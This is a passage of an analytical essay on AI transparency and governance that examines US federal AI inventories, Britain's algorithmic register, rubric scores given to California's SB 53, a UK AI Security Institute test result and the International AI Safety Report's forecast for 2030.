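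Principles may also be missing from the documents agencies use to spend money. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a review of 407 federal funding opportunities related to AI, of which only nine contained explicit safeguards for its use.

### The same systems a year later

The combined federal AI inventory grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, according to Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. They also cite a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories.

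Das and colleagues examined how the descriptions of individual systems changed from one year to the next. Many entries had no permanent identifying number, so the researchers matched them by title and description, partly with software and partly by hand. They found 1,332 uses of AI in both the 2024 and the 2025 lists, but probably missed some systems that agencies had renamed or merged.

The list improved in some ways. Among agencies that had to state who developed a system, blank answers fell from about one in five to under 3%. But the form also changed, from 10 questions in 2023 to 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The 2025 form dropped the question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement. Agencies also reported common commercial tools in a separate file with much less detail. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about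 what data they gave it or who checked its output.

An agency also has some control over which questions it must answer. If it classifies a deployed system as "high-impact", it has to report on testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals. Of the 272 matched systems that agencies had described in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 were no longer classified as high-impact in 2025. For 28 of these, the agency chose a category that required no explanation, and it gave none for 18. The government had merged two older categories into one, so some of the changes may be legitimate, but readers can't tell which.

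The remaining 16 went into a category for systems that seem high-impact but, in the agency's view, are not. Agencies must justify putting a system in this category. The whole 2025 list contains 109 such justifications but only 69 different texts. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, and that sentence only restated the legal definition. It may be true of all 32 systems, but an outsider learns from it only that the department thinks the definition does not apply, which the classification had already shown.

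PATTERN is a tool that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. One part of the department classified it as high-impact, but another part of the same department did not. They may use the scores differently, but neither entry explains why the classifications differ.

Agencies left many of the most important answers blank. They did not answer the question about potential harm for 102 of the high-impact systems in use in 2025, or 45%, and 94 of those systems belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail, including patients' race, age and medical history, but in 2025 it left the questions about that data blank. Anyone who read only the newer list would know less about the system, so old copies are worth keeping.

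These gaps don't show a general decline in openness. Das and colleagues compared answers about security approval and found that the Department of Justice had 105 of the 110 systems that gained an answer, while Veterans Affairs had 84 of the 89 that lost one. Two offices filling in a form differently could have produced most of the change. Blank boxes could be a sign of decoupling, a staff shortage or a clerical mistake.

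Britain also has a register, where public bodies describe a tool's purpose, its data, its risks and who oversees it. They follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January. That looks low for a whole government. The number is hard to interpret without a count of the tools in use, because a department with one record could be using one tool or fifty.

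Registers in other countries seldom have fields for information about risks, appeals or outside evaluation, according to a study of 72 countries cited by Das and colleagues. A complete entry might therefore leave out everything a reader needs to judge a system's safety.

### Scoring a law with a rubric

Some analysts score laws as others score model reports. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* gave SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles. Governance, safety and accountability each got 2, and data stewardship got 1. A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, rated the act on ten principles using a four-level scale. It rated the act "partial" on three, "vague" on five and "absent" on two.

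Five months earlier, the same framework had produced almost the opposite result. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) gave the bill 5 out of 5 for safety, transparency and accountability, and 4 for governance. A note describes that analysis as the unedited output of a language model, Claude Opus 4.1. The January gap analysis has no such note, so it is unclear whether a model helped produce its scores.

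The August version of the bill still required independent audits, which legislators later dropped. That could explain much of the fall in the accountability score. It can't explain as much of the fall in the safety score, because the model's 5 for safety was based on safety protocols, risk assessments, incident reports and enforcement, and the final act kept versions of all four.

The method of scoring probably matters more. In August the formula was

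score = 5 × (0.40 × obligations + 0.30 × enforcement + 0.20 × definition + 0.10 × keywords)

with each part apparently running from 0 to 1. Consider an imaginary law under which every developer "shall publish a statement that it takes safety seriously" or pay a fine. It has a clear obligation and a penalty. If it earned full marks for those two parts and nothing for the others, it would score 3.5, which the rules round up to 4. The formula rewards a legislature for requiring something and pays little attention to whether the thing is worth having.

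In January, by contrast, the essay compared SB 53 with a demanding ideal. Its main argument is that the act makes companies describe what they are doing without making them prove it works. The vetoed bill SB 1047, for example, would have prohibited the release of some unsafe models. The argument is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but it has little to do with whether the act's wording is clear. The gap analysis calls SB 53 "vague" on safety partly because it doesn't prohibit such releases. Leaving out a rule doesn't make the act vague, and its numerical definition of catastrophic risk is quite specific.

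The essay also claims that the act addresses accountability only through incident reports and whistleblower protections, which overlooks the act's ban on false and misleading statements. A reader can correct such a mistake because the essay explains each score in words. Those explanations and the list of missing provisions are more useful than the average score of 1.75, which depends on the essay's selection of four principles from a list of 37.

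### A test result and a forecast

Public bodies also publish technical findings, some much more definite than anything in a declaration. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute named the task and gave the number of attempts and successes, so another team with the same model and simulation could repeat the test and get a different result.

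With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A true rate of 1% is very unlikely, because a run of ten attempts would then include three or more successes only about once in 9,000 times. A moderate rate can also be dangerous, because attackers can try again. At a true rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of at least one success.

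The figure doesn't show how the model would do against a real company. To judge that, a reader would need to know how closely the simulation resembled a real network and whether it included defenders.

In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress in AI could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This excludes little except a decline, so it has almost no content on Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure. It is also hard to imagine what could happen by 2030 that would prove it wrong.

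Yet many people would reject it, because they are sure either that AI is about to improve itself very quickly or that progress is about to stall. If the evidence clearly favoured either group, a report written with guidance from more than 100 experts would probably have given a narrower range. Readers can therefore learn something about the state of the evidence from the width of the range, though very little about the future.

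The wide range probably reflects more than a wish among so many experts to avoid an argument. Governments and international organisations nominated the report's advisory panel, which might have added to the pressure to avoid one, but the writing team had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto a sentence as it could at a summit. The team was also specific elsewhere, which would be unlikely if it were merely avoiding commitment. The same report states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

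Bengio and colleagues also give reasons for their forecast, suggesting that shortages of data or energy could slow progress and that AI systems could speed it up by helping with AI research. A legislator can't plan for all three futures equally, but could require developers to report how much of their research AI now does, and decide in advance what level would call for stricter rules.

The range would be more useful if the team had defined each outcome and given it a probability, for example 20% for a slowdown, 50% for steady progress and 30% for dramatic acceleration. Readers could then compare the forecast with rival ones and score them all in 2030. Bengio writes in his foreword that this edition draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. Readers who need more than the summary's range can start with those.
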